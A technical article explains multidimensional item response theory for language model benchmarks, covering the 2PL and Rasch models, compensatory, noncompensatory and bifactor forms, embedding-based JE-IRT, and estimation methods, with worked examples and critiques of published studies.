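# Multidimensional item response theory applied to language model benchmarks

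## The response matrix and the one-ability model

Item response theory (IRT) is a branch of statistics that models how each right or wrong answer on a test depends on the test-taker's ability, which nobody can observe directly, and on the properties of the question, especially its difficulty. The theory comes from educational and psychological testing, and international school surveys such as PISA rely on it. In the last decade, researchers have also applied it to language models, which developers compare on benchmarks (fixed collections of questions with known answers). The simplest IRT models give each language model a single ability. Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) gives it several, perhaps one for arithmetic and another for recalling facts.

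### What an average leaves out

The raw material is a response matrix. It has one row per language model, one column per item (a benchmark question or task), and in each cell a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. A leaderboard usually reports only the average of each row. *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions* (2020), a paper from psychometrics (the science of psychological measurement), contains a tiny matrix that shows what goes missing. Here it is with language models in place of the respondents:

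| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

All four language models average 50%, and exactly half of them solve each item, so the items also look equally hard. Anyone who saw only these averages would guess a 50% chance of success in every cell, even though the table follows a perfectly regular pattern. If items 1–3 tested arithmetic and items 4–6 tested French grammar, a buyer who needed French would have no use for A but couldn't tell that from the averages.

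Real matrices contain the same kind of reversal, though in a messier form. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models built on Llama 3 70B using 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning and language tasks. OpenBuddy scored 64.97% and Smaug 64.85%, a gap of seven answers. OpenBuddy did better at ordering adjectives, and Smaug did better at logical deduction about three objects. Per-task averages can also hide reversals. Two variants of Mistral 7B finished four answers apart on a 250-item task about humorous misspellings of names, but one led by about 30 percentage points where the correct option was A, and the other led by about 35 points where it was C. Luo and colleagues picked these pairs as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how common such reversals are.

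### The two-parameter logistic formula

The workhorse of IRT is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. It gives the probability that a language model answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The language model's ability is written θ (theta). The item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability.

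If an item has difficulty b = 0.5 and discrimination a = 1.5, and a weak language model has θ = −1, the quantity inside the brackets is 1.5 × (−1 − 0.5) = −2.25, and σ(−2.25) is about 0.10. The table shows the same calculation for two stronger language models and for a second item with the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5.

| Ability θ | Chance of success, a = 1.5 | Chance of success, a = 0.5 |
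|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 62% |

Difficulty is the ability at which success is 50% likely, and the two items have the same difficulty. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of success changes around that point. Between the weakest and strongest language models, the chance of success differs by 72 percentage points on the first item and 30 on the second. Ability has no natural unit, so analysts usually fix the scale by giving the pool of test-takers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A θ of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above that pool's average, and the same language model's θ would change if the pool did.

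Multiplying out the bracket gives an equivalent form, σ(aθ + d), with an intercept d = −ab (here −0.75). A higher d means an easier item when discrimination stays the same. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), a review for statisticians, uses this form because it extends directly to several abilities.

The 2PL uses some of the information that an average discards. If the item parameters are known, the probability of a row of answers is the product of the probabilities of its cells. In the logarithm of that product, only one term depends on both the answers and the ability, and it is θ multiplied by the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly. A correct answer to a more discriminating item therefore counts for more, and two test-takers with equal totals can receive different ability estimates. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*,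 Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) observed this among crowd workers, some of whom answered more items correctly than others but received lower ability estimates.

If every item has the same discrimination, the weighted sum reduces to a count of correct answers. This special case is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter or 1PL model. Truong and Koyejo (2025) prove in *AI Measurement Science* that under this model the count contains all the information about ability in the row. This gives leaderboard averages a theoretical justification, but only for benchmarks whose items all discriminate equally well.

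Analysts normally require the discrimination a to be positive. As Luo and colleagues point out, a language model with higher ability then has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. A therefore cannot be predicted to do better than C on item 1 and worse on item 4, so no choice of positive values reproduces the small matrix above. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, allow negative discriminations because these help to expose items with a wrong answer key. With negative values on items 4–6, a single axis would reproduce the whole matrix, but "more ability" would then mean doing worse on half the test, contrary to the usual sense of the word.

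Even a test-taker with very low ability sometimes guesses a multiple-choice item correctly. The three-parameter version (3PL) therefore adds a minimum probability of success, c, which is about 25% for an item with four equally plausible options. A four-parameter version also adds a maximum, because even the best test-takers can miss items that are broken or ambiguous.

### Local independence

Multiplying the cell probabilities together, as above, assumes local independence, which means that answers to different items are unrelated given ability. Items can still be correlated across the whole pool of models. Suppose half the language models are weak and solve each of two items 20% of the time, while the other half are strong and solve each 80% of the time. Each item then has a 50% success rate overall, so if the items were unrelated, both would be solved 25% of the time. The actual figure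 is 34%, because the strong half tends to get both right. Within each half, the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on the other, so ability accounts for the entire correlation.

Giving a language model each item in a fresh conversation prevents one answer from affecting the next, but it does not guarantee local independence. Two French items both depend on proficiency in French, so if θ measures only overall performance, responses to them will still be correlated after accounting for θ.

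In the small matrix, a Rasch fit gives all four language models the same ability, because their totals are equal, and gives every cell a 50% chance of a correct answer. It therefore predicts that 25% of the language models will solve both items 1 and 2, but 50% do. It also predicts 25% for items 1 and 4, but no language model solves both. The leftover correlations are positive within each half of the test and negative between the halves. A 2PL with positive discriminations can remove only some of them. It can reproduce items 1–3 by ranking A and B above C and D, but items 4–6 run against that ranking, so the leftover correlation among them remains. A second ability would account for it. Analysts run the same check on real data by comparing the fit's predictions with how often language models get both items in a pair right or both wrong.

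A leftover correlation shows that one ability is not enough, but it doesn't identify what is missing. The missing factor may be something few people would call an ability, such as a leaning towards the letter C. The disagreement between the two Mistral variants, for example, followed the letter of the correct option.

Researchers disagree about how much of this structure benchmark data contain. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, list a single ability among the standard assumptions that "generally hold" for language models. Truong and Koyejo write that benchmarks are "rarely homogeneous" and often mix items that test different capabilities. The problem is at least as old as the use of IRT in language processing. Lalor and colleagues studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They found three factors in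 the answers, one for each label, and had to build separate scales. Their test-takers were people, so this is only indirect evidence about language models.

### From psychology to leaderboards

Chen and colleagues trace IRT back to Charles Spearman's 1904 factor model of intelligence and Derrick Lawley's work in the 1940s. In their account, the 1960s followed with Georg Rasch's model and the general framework of Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, published in the same volume as Allan Birnbaum's 2PL and 3PL. Lalor and colleagues brought IRT into language processing in 2016. They calibrated their items on roughly a thousand people per 90-item set, then placed one neural network on that human scale. By 2021, researchers were fitting IRT models to the responses of machines instead of people. Rodriguez and colleagues did this for a question-answering leaderboard, found that the IRT rankings were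 more stable than rankings by accuracy, and briefly tried a multidimensional variant. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) put 29 datasets on one scale to see which could still separate strong systems; several popular ones, including SNLI and MNLI, largely could not. The use of IRT spread quickly from 2024, helped by tinyBenchmarks and metabench, which estimate benchmark scores from a few selected items. More recent work uses the scale for other purposes. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, fits a 2PL to several benchmarks and finds that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it.

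All of this depends on item-level results, which many benchmark reports leave out. Public leaderboards are the largest source, especially Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, along with HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite. Other researchers run the language models themselves or use purpose-built collections such as the WILD dataset. The matrices vary a great deal in shape:

| Response matrix | Test-takers | Items |
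|---|---|---|
| Lalor and colleagues (people) | 976 and 983 | 90 per set |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 161 | 11,873 |
| HELM, as used by Truong and Koyejo | 172 | 217,268 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, as used by Truong and Koyejo | 4,416 | 21,176 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | 41,871 |

Human tests typically have many test-takers and few items, whereas language model data usually have tens or hundreds of test-takers and thousands of items. This makes each item's parameters harder to estimate, because they depend on a single column with one entry per test-taker. Zhou and colleagues estimate four parameters per item from columns of at most twelve zeros and ones. If every test-taker answers an item correctly, or every one answers it incorrectly, its column gives no information about discrimination. Vania and colleagues found that 4% of their items were like this.

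An item's high discrimination in a small pool of language models may be due to chance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which treats prompts as items and safe responses as correct answers, tested this by splitting its pool of models in two and fitting a 2PL to each half. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of it in the second half on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. Priors, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

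Even the thousands of rows in the Open LLM Leaderboard provide less information than the same number of independent test-takers would. IRT assumes that test-takers are independent, but many language models are variants of a common ancestor, like the two Mistrals above. Vania and colleagues had 90 rows, but these came from 18 language models, each saved at five stages of training. The rows also don't represent a natural population. As Truong and Koyejo note, the population consists of whatever researchers chose to evaluate. Language models can also be deterministic, giving the same answer to the same question every time. An 82% chance of success is then better read as the share of language models at that ability that would get such an item right, not as one language model's success rate over repeated attempts.

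One-ability fits are still widely used despite these difficulties. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses the 2PL formula but treats a whole benchmark as one item, with a score anywhere between 0 and 1. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

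A single number is convenient for a trend line of that sort and may well be enough. It is less suited to choosing between two language models with similar scores. The formula predicts that the one with the higher index will do better on every benchmark, so if it leads in coding and trails in mathematics, the reversal can only be treated as noise.

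## How several abilities combine to produce a correct answer

MIRT can predict that one language model will do better in coding and another in mathematics, because each item has a separate discrimination for each ability. For two abilities the formula is:

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

For any number of abilities it is P(correct) = σ(a·θ + d), where the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add the results".

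θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, each on a scale where the pool's average is 0. The discriminations a₁ and a₂, which psychometricians also call loadings, show how strongly each ability affects this particular item. If a₂ is zero, the second ability makes no difference to it. The intercept d is a single number per item, however many abilities there are. It sets the chance of success for a language model with average abilities, which is 50% if d = 0 and 27% if d = −1. With only one ability, the formula is the 2PL again.

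Suppose the first ability is arithmetic and the second is French. Item 1 is a calculation with a short instruction in French, item 2 is a grammar question that mentions a few numbers, and item 3 is a word problem in French. All three have d = 0. Language model A is good at arithmetic and average at French, and model B is good at French and average at arithmetic.

| | Item 1, a = (1.2, 0.2) | Item 2, a = (0.2, 1.2) | Item 3, a = (0.8, 0.8) | Expected total |
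|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, θ = (1.5, 0) | 86% | 57% | 77% | 2.2 |
| B, θ = (0, 1.5) | 57% | 86% | 77% | 2.2 |

A's probability of answering item 1 correctly, for instance, is σ(1.2 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0) = σ(1.8), or about 0.86. The two language models have equal expected totals, but the one more likely to answer item 1 correctly is less likely to answer item 2 correctly. A 2PL with positive discriminations cannot produce this reversal, but the multidimensional model does so even though all its loadings are positive.

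The swap happens only because the items weight the two abilities differently. If all three items had loadings of (0.8, 0.8), only the sum θ₁ + θ₂ would matter, and A and B would have the same chance on every item. A benchmark can therefore require several abilities and still look one-dimensional if all its items weight them in the same proportions.

### Direction, length and distance

An item's two loadings also define an arrow on a plot with one ability on each axis. In the 1980s, the psychometrician Mark Reckase worked out how to read the item's properties from this arrow. Morillo-Cuadrado and Luzardo-Verde (2025) retrace his derivation in *A Generalized Definition of Multidimensional Item Response Theory Parameters*.

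From any point on the map, a small step in direction u changes the chance of success P at the rate P(1 − P) × (a·u). This rate is highest when the step follows the arrow. It is zero when the step is at right angles to the arrow, because the gain on one ability then exactly cancels the loss on the other. The direction of the arrow therefore shows which mix of abilities the item measures.

The factor P(1 − P) peaks at ¼, where success is 50% likely, so the steepest slope anywhere on the map is a quarter of the arrow's length, √(a₁² + a₂²). In the 2PL, the steepest slope is a quarter of a, so the arrow's length measures the item's overall discrimination as a does in the 2PL. Reckase and McKinley (1991) proposed this measure in *The discriminating power of items that measure more than one dimension* and demonstrated it on the ACT Mathematics Usage Test.

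An item's overall difficulty is −d divided by the length of its discrimination vector. This is the distance from the average test-taker to the nearest point where success is 50% likely, and it is negative if the average test-taker has a better than even chance. In the 2PL, the same calculation, −d/a, gives the difficulty parameter b.

| Item | Angle from the arithmetic axis | Overall discrimination | Overall difficulty |
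|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a = (1.2, 0.2) | 9° | 1.22 | 0 |
| 2, a = (0.2, 1.2) | 81° | 1.22 | 0 |
| 3, a = (0.8, 0.8) | 45° | 1.13 | 0 |

Lowering the intercept of item 3 to −0.8 would raise its overall difficulty to 0.8 / 1.13 = 0.71. The point nearest the origin with a 50% chance of a correct answer would then be (0.5, 0.5), half a unit above average on both abilities.

Items from real tests often point in directions that their writers did not intend. In *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, Briggs fits a model with two abilities to the answers of 4,493 school students on 20 reading items. Ten items were meant to test word structure, and the other ten were meant to test sentence processing. The two groups generally lean towards different axes, but four items lie within five degrees of the diagonal, so they measure an almost even blend of the two abilities. The exact angles depend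 on where the analyst places the axes, a choice called rotation that the data do not determine.

The usual formulas for length and angle are also correct only when the abilities are uncorrelated. Morillo-Cuadrado and Luzardo-Verde give the example of an item with the same loading a on two abilities. If the abilities are uncorrelated, the item's overall discrimination is √2 × a, or about 1.4a. If they are perfectly correlated, they are one ability, and the item's discrimination is 2a. The general formula for two standardized abilities with correlation ρ is √(a₁² + a₂² + 2ρa₁a₂). The correlation matters for language models because their abilities tend to rise together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.78 between two factors in language models' test scores. With that correlation, item 3 would have an overall discrimination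 of 1.51 instead of 1.13.

Some analysts give an item a separate difficulty for each ability. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) does this, with AI-text detectors as the test-takers and texts as the items. In the compensatory formula, however, these difficulties affect the predicted probability only through their sum, weighted by the loadings. Many sets of difficulties give the same sum, so the responses alone cannot determine the separate values.

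### When strength on one ability cannot offset weakness on another

A third language model, C, has abilities (0.75, 0.75). On the French word problem it ties with A, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.75 and 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0 both equal 1.2. Psychometricians call the formula compensatory because enough strength on one ability can offset any amount of weakness on another. A language model with very poor French (θ₂ = −3) would have the same 77% chance of answering correctly as A and C if its arithmetic ability were 4.5.

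That is hard to believe of a word problem in French. A reader who cannot understand the question will not solve it, however good their arithmetic. The noncompensatory form, which Briggs traces to a 1978 proposal by Sympson, therefore gives each ability its own probability of success and multiplies them:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the item's difficulties on the two abilities. Each factor can also have its own discrimination, which this version sets to 1. With both difficulties at zero, A and C no longer tie:

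| | Compensatory, a = (0.8, 0.8), d = 0 | Noncompensatory, b = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A, θ = (1.5, 0) | 0.77 | 0.82 × 0.50 = 0.41 |
| C, θ = (0.75, 0.75) | 0.77 | 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46 |

The numbers in the last column are lower because these settings give a language model with average abilities a 50% chance under the first form and 25% under the second, not because the item is meaningfully harder. The important change is that the balanced language model now beats the lopsided one. A would need an arithmetic ability of about 2.5 to catch up with C without improving its French. However much its arithmetic improved, its chance could never exceed 50%, because the product cannot exceed its smaller factor. Better arithmetic still helps below that ceiling, so Briggs prefers the term "partially compensatory".

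The choice between the forms matters only for items that draw on more than one ability. If each item depends on a single ability, which psychometricians call simple structure, the two forms coincide because there is nothing to offset. Test-takers with uneven abilities, like A, are the most informative. A pool in which every language model was as good at arithmetic as at French would provide little evidence about which form is right.

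### A comparison on planning tasks

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms on ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of planning puzzles. Each puzzle describes a small world, such as a delivery network, and the actions available in it. The benchmark has eight tasks of 130 items each. The tasks include determining which actions are possible now, what an action would change, where a proposed plan first fails, which actions could never become possible, and which facts every successful plan must make true along the way.

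The test-takers were open-weight language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with at most 27 billion parameters. Each ran under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning step by step before answering, and working as an agent with scratch files. Each combination of language model and condition was one row of the response matrix. The comparison of fits used 27 rows from nine language models.

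Huang and colleagues hid a fifth of the cells at a time and measured how well each fitted model predicted them, using held-out loss (the average negative log-likelihood of the hidden answers). They also calculated the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit to the data and penalizes each parameter. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Abilities | Form | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy | AIC |
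|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 |
| 2 | Compensatory | 0.353 | 84.7% | 23,033 |
| 2 | Noncompensatory | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 |
| 3 | Noncompensatory | 0.321 | 86.2% | 22,824 |
| 4 | Noncompensatory | 0.319 | 86.3% | 24,773 |

Two abilities in the product form predict hidden answers better than one does, and a third and fourth add little, so Huang and colleagues settled on two. Because the compensatory model did poorly, they also concluded that strength in one planning ability cannot fully offset weakness in the other.

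The second conclusion doesn't follow. In Huang and colleagues' compensatory version, every loading equals 1, so only the sum of the abilities enters the formula. The abilities of A, B and C above each add up to 1.5, so this version would give all three the same chance of answering any given item correctly. Two abilities that appear only as a sum are equivalent to one ability, and the extra parameters are redundant, which explains why held-out accuracy did not change. Huang and colleagues did not include an ordinary compensatory fit, in which loadings differ between items. Such a fit can predict reversals and might have done as well as the product form.

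Huang and colleagues also cite the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) as support for two abilities, but that result depends on the sample size used. The BIC penalty grows with the logarithm of the sample size, and their figures correspond to a sample size of nine, the number of language models. With 27, the number of rows, the one-ability fit would have the better BIC by more than 1,100 points. The case for a second ability therefore rests mainly on AIC and the held-out predictions.

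Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability in the two-ability fit as operational reasoning, which means checking single actions and their immediate effects. They interpret the second as structural enumeration, which means working out everything that could or must happen across the whole puzzle. Finding the first error in a plan is hard on the first dimension (1.5) and easy on the second (−1.6). Naming an action that could never become possible is extremely hard on the second (3.6), and listing the actions possible now is hard on both.

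Larger language models were much better at operational reasoning but hardly differed from smaller ones at structural enumeration. In a regression, the coefficients on the logarithm of the parameter count were 4.34 and 0.07, respectively. Step-by-step reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and slightly lowered structural enumeration. Size may have had little effect on structural enumeration partly because some items were too hard to distinguish between the models, which solved only about 3% of the items that ask for an impossible action. The answer format also mattered. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on a yes/no version of the same task was 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

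The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, correct list of what was reachable in each puzzle, so that it no longer had to work this out itself. On items that ask about reachable facts, accuracy rose from 57% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 70%. A list supporting the wrong answer lowered accuracy to 36%. When they added the assisted language model to the fit as a new row, its estimated structural ability was higher than before, and its estimated operational ability showed no clear change. Gemma 4 12B showed the same pattern.

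This is better evidence for a distinct second ability than the fit statistics are, but most of the gain came from one task. The list raised Qwen's accuracy on impossible actions only from 7% to 10%, and its accuracy on facts that must hold at some point in every plan fell from 54% to 52%. A general-purpose method in which the language model reviews its earlier failures raised accuracy on those facts to 65% without any list.

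### One general ability plus specific ones

The examples so far give all abilities the same scope, but another common arrangement has one broad ability that affects every item and several narrow ones that each affect only some items. *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests* (Ackerman, Gierl and Walker, 2003) describes a 35-item mathematics test for ninth-grade students in Alberta. Two experienced teachers judged that all the items required general mathematical ability and that six also required spatial ability.

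The bifactor form extends this pattern to the whole test. Each item loads on the general ability and on exactly one specific ability:

P(correct) = σ(a_g θ_g + a_s θ_s + d)

Here g stands for general and s for the specific ability for the item's group. This is the compensatory formula with most of the loadings fixed at zero. For benchmark data, the natural groups are the benchmarks, and *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a version in which each benchmark has its own specific ability.

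The bifactor form normally assumes that the general and specific abilities are uncorrelated. The general ability then accounts for whatever the groups have in common, and each specific ability measures only what is left. A coding ability of zero therefore means that the language model codes about as well as its general ability would suggest, which may be above or below average.

Suppose a coding item has a general loading of 1, a specific loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 0. One language model has a general ability of 1.5 and a specific coding ability of −0.5. Another has 0.5 on both. The first has a 75% chance of solving the item and the second 71%, although the second would rank higher on a chart of specific coding ability.

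Assuming that abilities are uncorrelated makes it easy to divide the variation in scores between general and specific sources, but *AI Cartography* notes that real capabilities are unlikely to be uncorrelated. For instance, skill at long calculations might raise scores on a physics benchmark and a finance benchmark but not on a trivia benchmark. A bifactor model with one specific ability per benchmark has no dimension for that skill. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) loosens the restriction by keeping the general ability and letting all tasks share the remaining dimensions.

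When researchers fit this form, the general ability often explains much more of the variance than the specific ones. In Briggs's reading data, it accounts for 34% of the variance in the items, compared with 2% and 4% for the two specific skills. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* fits a bifactor model to scores on 12 tests and attributes about 66% of the variance to the general factor. The model also needed three extra correlations between pairs of tests, so the planned factors did not explain everything the tests had in common.

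A plausible specific ability can also be barely detectable. Ackerman and colleagues checked their teachers' judgment against the answers of 6,000 students. The test scored 0.13 on an index where values below 0.10 indicate a single dimension, and the six spatial items never formed a separate group.

### Abilities computed from the text of the question

All the forms above estimate an item's parameters from language models' right and wrong answers to it, so they can't predict anything about a question that no model has attempted. *JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calculating the parameters from the wording of the question.

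Their method starts with a text encoder, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers known as an embedding. A second, smaller network converts this into a point q on a map, which may have anything from a few dimensions to several hundred. Each language model has its own point m on the same map. Training adjusts the smaller network and the language models' points until the formula predicts the observed answers as well as possible:

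P(correct) = σ(q·m / ‖q‖ − ‖q‖)

Here ‖q‖ is the distance from the origin to q. The first term measures how far the language model's point lies in the question's direction, so a question's direction represents the kind of ability it needs. The second term makes questions harder the further they lie from the origin.

This is the compensatory formula with two restrictions. The vector a is q / ‖q‖, which always has a length of 1, and d is −‖q‖. Every item therefore has the same overall discrimination, as in the Rasch model. No item has a positive intercept, because a length cannot be negative. A language model at the origin therefore never has more than a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, and it needs to lie far out in the direction of q to have a high chance.

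The method also assumes that questions with similar wording make similar demands. Yao and colleagues prove a version of this for their map, where any language model must have nearly the same chance of answering two questions correctly if the questions are equally difficult and point in nearly the same direction. Only testing can show whether the networks place questions correctly. A small change in wording, such as an added "not", can alter what a question requires while leaving most of the text the same.

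Yao and colleagues trained JE-IRT on the answers of 112 language models to questions from ten benchmarks. Always guessing the more common result for each benchmark correctly predicts whether an answer is correct 71.1% of the time. EmbedLLM, an earlier embedding method with 252 dimensions, reaches 74.1%. With the better of two text encoders, JE-IRT is more accurate than both using only 16 dimensions, and its accuracy peaks at around 256 dimensions. These gains over guessing by benchmark are modest, but they are useful for choosing between language models. Sending each question to the model JE-IRT predicted was most likely to answer it correctly gave 65.2% correct answers, compared with 55.6% for always using the best model overall.

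The 256 dimensions give the system room to arrange the questions, but they don't each represent an ability. Directions in this space are more meaningful than its axes. Yao and colleagues found one such direction by comparing mathematics questions with all others. A virology question about the prevalence of a disease pointed the same way because solving it requires division. They also grouped questions by direction in MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school and university subjects, and the groups only partly matched the official subjects.

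Their argument against a single ability is weaker than the system itself. They observe that language models with higher overall accuracy often miss questions that weaker ones solve, and conclude that no common ranking exists. But the 2PL predicts only the probability of a correct answer, so such misses are consistent with it. If a weaker language model has a 50% chance on every item in a set and a stronger one has 80%, the stronger one will miss about a fifth of the items that the weaker one gets right. These misses are evidence against a single ability only if they occur more often than chance would produce.

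Adding a new language model takes few answers, because the questions' positions are already fixed and only the model's own point has to be estimated. With a tenth of the usual answers, accuracy came within half a percentage point of full training. Adding new kinds of questions is harder. When Yao and colleagues left a whole benchmark out of training, accuracy on it fell only slightly for MathQA and LogiQA but much more for MMLU and for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The encoder can place any question on the map, but the training answers may contain little evidence about each language model's ability in that question's direction.

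## Fitting the model with few test-takers and many items

An analyst fitting these formulas starts with only a response matrix. If the analyst knew every language model's abilities, finding an item's parameters would be an ordinary logistic regression, with the abilities as predictors and the item's column of zeros and ones as the outcome. If the analyst knew the item parameters instead, the same kind of regression on a row would give that language model's abilities. Both are unknown, so analysts can average over the possible abilities, approximate a probability distribution for every unknown, or search jointly for the best single value of each unknown.

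### Averaging over the abilities

Marginal maximum likelihood treats each language model's ability as a random draw from a fixed distribution, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It estimates the item parameters by maximizing the probability of the observed responses, averaged over that distribution. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes expectation-maximization (EM) as the classic algorithm for this.

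Suppose, for simplicity, that ability can take only three values, −1.5, 0 and 1.5, with prior probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The current guess for each of two items is a = 1 and d = 0, so language models at these levels solve either item 18%, 50% and 82% of the time, respectively. One language model solves both. The expectation step multiplies each prior probability by the chance of two right answers, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This gives probabilities of 2.8% for the lowest ability, 41.6% for the middle one and 55.6% for the highest.

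The maximization step then runs a logistic regression for each item. In each regression, the language model counts as 0.028 of a test-taker with an ability of −1.5, 0.416 of one with an ability of 0 and 0.556 of one with an ability of 1.5. The new item parameters change the probabilities of the abilities, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

In practice, the grid of abilities is finer, and its size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 15 points per ability, two abilities need 225 grid points, four need 50,625 and ten need more than 500 billion. Chen and Zhang consider the basic algorithm barely feasible beyond about five dimensions. Some variants replace the grid with random draws. For example, stochastic EM draws one plausible ability vector per test-taker in each round and averages the item parameters over the later rounds.

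The method produces one value for each item parameter and the averaged likelihood needed to compute AIC and BIC. A separate calculation then estimates the abilities. The method is suited to fits with only a few abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used it to fit one to four abilities to the responses of 134 language models to 5,055 prompts.

### Approximating every unknown with a distribution

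A Bayesian fit gives every ability and item parameter a prior distribution, then combines the priors with the responses to obtain a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is given the data. The exact posterior is too complicated to calculate, so variational inference approximates it with a simpler distribution, usually a separate normal distribution for each unknown. Gradient steps adjust the means and spreads to bring the approximation as close as possible to the true posterior. Each step can use a small batch of responses, which makes the method practical for large response matrices.

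The most common software for this is py-irt, which returns a mean and a variance for each parameter. Lalor and Rodriguez (2022) compared its speed with that of mirt, a popular R package, by fitting the Rasch model to random data. With more than 1,000 items, mirt could not complete the fit. On a GPU, py-irt took under a minute for 100 test-takers and more than 100,000 items.

Priors matter a great deal when test-takers are few. Vania and colleagues first tried very wide priors for the item parameters, N(0, 10³), and got degenerate runs, so they switched to N(0, 1). A hierarchical prior is instead partly estimated from the data. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) gave all loadings a common normal prior and estimated its mean and spread as well. They did the same for the intercepts and abilities. If most loadings lie near 0.8, the fit pulls the loading of an item with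 ambiguous responses towards 0.8 rather than towards a value chosen in advance. Maia Polo and colleagues then used only the means of the fitted distributions.

It is unclear how much accuracy is lost for this speed. Wu, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Item Response Theory*, reported that their own variational algorithm was fast without being less accurate. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, found py-irt substantially less accurate than the alternatives on simulated data and left it out of their later comparisons. These results concern different software, so they may both be right. The variances also tend to be too small, making the estimates look more certain than they are, because separate distributions ignore correlations between the unknowns.

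Variational fits are still popular for small panels. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) used py-irt for both exploratory and confirmatory fits to the safety benchmark HarmBench. It kept responses binary because graded scores would have added several thresholds per item to estimate from the same small pool of language models.

### Searching for everything at once

Joint estimation treats both abilities and item parameters as fixed numbers and looks for the combination that makes the responses most probable. It had a bad reputation for decades because, on a test of fixed length, its errors do not vanish however many people take the test. Each additional test-taker adds another unknown ability and only a few answers to estimate it from. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) argued that the method deserves a better reputation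 because the errors vanish when the numbers of test-takers and items both grow.

Benchmark data have many items but few test-takers. Thousands of items are enough to estimate each language model's abilities well, but each additional item adds new parameters and only one response per model from which to estimate them. Chen and Zhang describe a version of joint estimation that limits the size of each parameter. The average squared error of its predicted probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/min(N, J), where N is the number of test-takers and J the number of items. With 134 language models and 5,055 items, min(N, J) is 134, so doubling the number of items would not improve this rate.

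Krumdick and colleagues used joint estimation for the WILD dataset, which has 65 language models and 109,564 items. Their objective combines the log-likelihood of the responses, a standard normal prior on the abilities, and a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the loadings. At each step, the algorithm calculates the gap between every observed response and its predicted probability. If language models with a high second ability solve an item more often than the fit predicts, the algorithm raises the item's loading on that ability. The penalty pushes loadings towards zero unless the responses support them.

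The penalty does little in the paper's basic formula, σ(α(K·θ − δ)), unless something limits α. Here K holds the loadings and α is an extra multiplier for each item. Doubling α while halving K and δ halves the penalty without changing any prediction. The formula behind the main results adds a general ability that is multiplied only by α, so the same rescaling would change the predictions.

A joint fit returns a single best value for each unknown, normally without a measure of uncertainty. It is a natural choice when the matrix is large and the goal is prediction. The search can end at a local optimum, so it helps to start from a good guess or to try several starting points.

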